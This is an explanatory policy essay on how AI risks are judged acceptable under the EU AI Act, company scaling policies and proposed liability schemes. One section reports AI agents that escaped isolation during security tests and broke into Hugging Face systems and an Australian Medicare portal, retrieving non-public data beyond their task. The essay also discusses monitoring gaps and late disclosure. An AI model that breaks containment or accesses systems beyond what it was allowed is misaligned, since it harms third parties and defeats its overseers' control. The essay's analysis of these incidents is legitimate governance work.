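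Another paragraph limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Some limit makes sense, because a provider cannot comply with a duty to fix what cannot be fixed. But on a literal reading, a provider would not have to assess a grave risk that it could not reasonably reduce in any of these ways.

Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. For example, the maker of the screening tool might have to commit to wrongly rejecting no more than 3% of qualified applicants, but it would set that limit itself.

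*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach unworkable. It supported amendments that would have added considerations of reasonableness and cost-benefit, guidance from regulators and more involvement of affected people. The Commission's draft covered "any" residual risk. The final Act covers only "relevant" residual risk, but it is no clearer about what is acceptable.

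### The EU code for general-purpose models

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties concerning systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from what those models can do. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may choose another, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

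Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company identifies the systemic risks and usually defines tiers of model capability for each one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the current model's abilities. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin, because its tests may understate what the model can do and people may get around its safeguards.

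The company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The code requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. It has no equivalent of the Commission's indicative death rate for driverless vehicles. Europe has long records of road deaths to base a figure on, but no such records of catastrophes caused by AI models.

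Before release, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report resembles the decision record a regulator might keep for a fleet. The company must also explain in the report whether outsiders influenced the decision, but the code does not require any outside influence.

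### Who sets the threshold inside a company?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Most of the policy's thresholds describe capabilities, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. One threshold, for AI that automates AI research, includes numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. These numbers measure what AI can do, not how much harm it may cause. Executives then judge whether the benefits justify the risks.

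In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development.

That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance a year of the same catastrophe. The total chance is 4.9%, and it would still be 3.9% if one company stopped. Each can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain if it stopped, and if they all act on that reasoning, none will stop. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by requiring its board and a separate trust to approve any decision in which this argument plays a major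 role. The policy also says that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company will not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to leadership, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

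A separate OpenAI document applies parts of this approach to the law in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but, unlike HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people, not how likely the harm is allowed to be.

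In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes the argument harder to complete than in aviation or nuclear power.

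### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems. During OpenAI's internal security tests, models escaped their isolation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, which belong to a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards and had no instruction to target Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models accessed real organizations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

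In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, on June 19, Australian time. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the incident may also have affected three other government systems.

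#### Had anyone accepted the risk?

OpenAI had accepted some risk by testing models with reduced safeguards, and relied on isolation to contain them. It had also focused its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous, so it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. But it appears not to have published any decision to accept a risk of break-ins at other organizations.

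OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, but this rule would not have forced such a decision in June, because it had not yet applied to any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first model that the company designated as Critical was Astra, in September.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes wider monitoring that uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI could therefore have monitored more widely, though this might not have prevented the Medicare breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had no say in whether the monitoring was worth that much computing power. Pedestrians don't choose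 automated cars either, but a public authority can set conditions on their behalf.

#### Who was told?

OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

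OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the agency's slow start shows that notice has to reach someone who can act on it. Companies that sign the EU code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make prompt reporting easier.

#### Did those affected have a remedy?

No scheme existed to pay for this kind of harm. The clearest loss was the cost of the investigation and repairs, which the Australian government could try to recover in court. To do so, it would probably have to prove carelessness by a foreign company that holds most of the evidence. If the agent had taken patients' records, many people might each have had a claim too small to pursue. Hardly anyone would sue over $50, for example, even if a million people each lost that much and the total loss was $50 million.

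In response to the breach, the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. These measures may prevent later breaches, but they do not compensate anyone for this one.

### Why compensation fails for very large losses

A regulator can permit a fleet on condition that someone pays the victims. That condition may be impossible to meet after a catastrophe. The US government values each death avoided at $14.2 million, so an event that killed 700,000 people would be a loss of about $10 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

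The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its reason to prevent the loss. If p is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, L the loss and W everything the company could pay, then

expected harm = p × L, but expected payment = p × W.

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, L is $10 trillion and W is $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $100 million. If it considered only its own liability, it would refuse a $200 million precaution that removed the whole risk.

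Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 cars can predict roughly how many will crash, but a fault in one AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But other insurers, including Munich Re, sell policies specifically for AI failures.

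In the worst cases, the victims and their families would be dead and there might be no working court, so a promise of payment cannot help to justify the risk. The decision to permit it has to be based on preventing the harm, and someone other than the company that profits would have to cap the probability of that harm.

### Proposals for making companies pay

Laws on advanced AI so far deal mainly with safety documents and reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not require insurance or create a compensation fund. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the EU's new product liability rules cover software. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

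#### Shared liability, as for nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a large nuclear accident in full and companies would not build reactors without protection from liability. Operators must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each American nuclear power site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this provides roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what further help to give. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

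Suppose ten AI developers each carried $500 million of insurance and promised $2 billion toward the damage from a disaster caused by any of the ten. The victims of one disaster could draw on $20.5 billion, which is far more than most companies could pay alone but only 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, as American nuclear operators began to do through an inspection body they created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

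Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it. Defenders can answer that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. A more serious difficulty is that the nuclear regulator licenses every reactor and knows where it is, but anyone can run a copy of an AI model once its developer has released it for download. Equal contributions also give safer developers no discount.

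Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that AI developers should have strict but limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. In a companion paper, Trout suggested that the government insure the risks private insurers won't cover and charge developers fees based on expert estimates of the danger. The government would collect money before a disaster, but the fees would depend on estimates that nobody could check against past losses.

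#### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require each developer to buy its own insurance. Victims of moderate accidents would then be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could also demand audits and charge careless developers more.

However, if insurers refuse to cover the largest risks, the requirement could effectively ban advanced models without anyone openly deciding to ban them. If the legislature sets the minimum coverage low enough for insurers to accept, catastrophic losses remain uncovered. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also has little financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $10 trillion one.

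#### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to make companies pay before the catastrophe. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In a simplified version,

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm / probability of the smaller harm.

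Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected harm of $10 million. It also creates a 1% chance of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. If the accident happens, the court adds $1 billion ($10 million / 0.01) to the $5 million the company owes for the damage. Before release, the company therefore expects to pay 1% of $1.005 billion, or $10.05 million, which equals the total expected harm from both events. This gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

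Weil's proposal deals directly with the missing incentive, which a shared fund and compulsory insurance do not fully address. But a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If that chance were one in 100,000, the award should be $10 billion. A catastrophe might also happen without any smaller accident first. A company can pay the award only if it has the money or insurance, so Weil would also require liability insurance.

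American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation.

Large awards could also discourage companies from looking for their own failures. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. If reporting such a breach could lead to a $1 billion award, the penalty for concealing it would have to be several times larger, since outsiders would discover only some breaches. Legislators would also have to require companies to keep and search their records, because a company could otherwise avoid the award by not searching.
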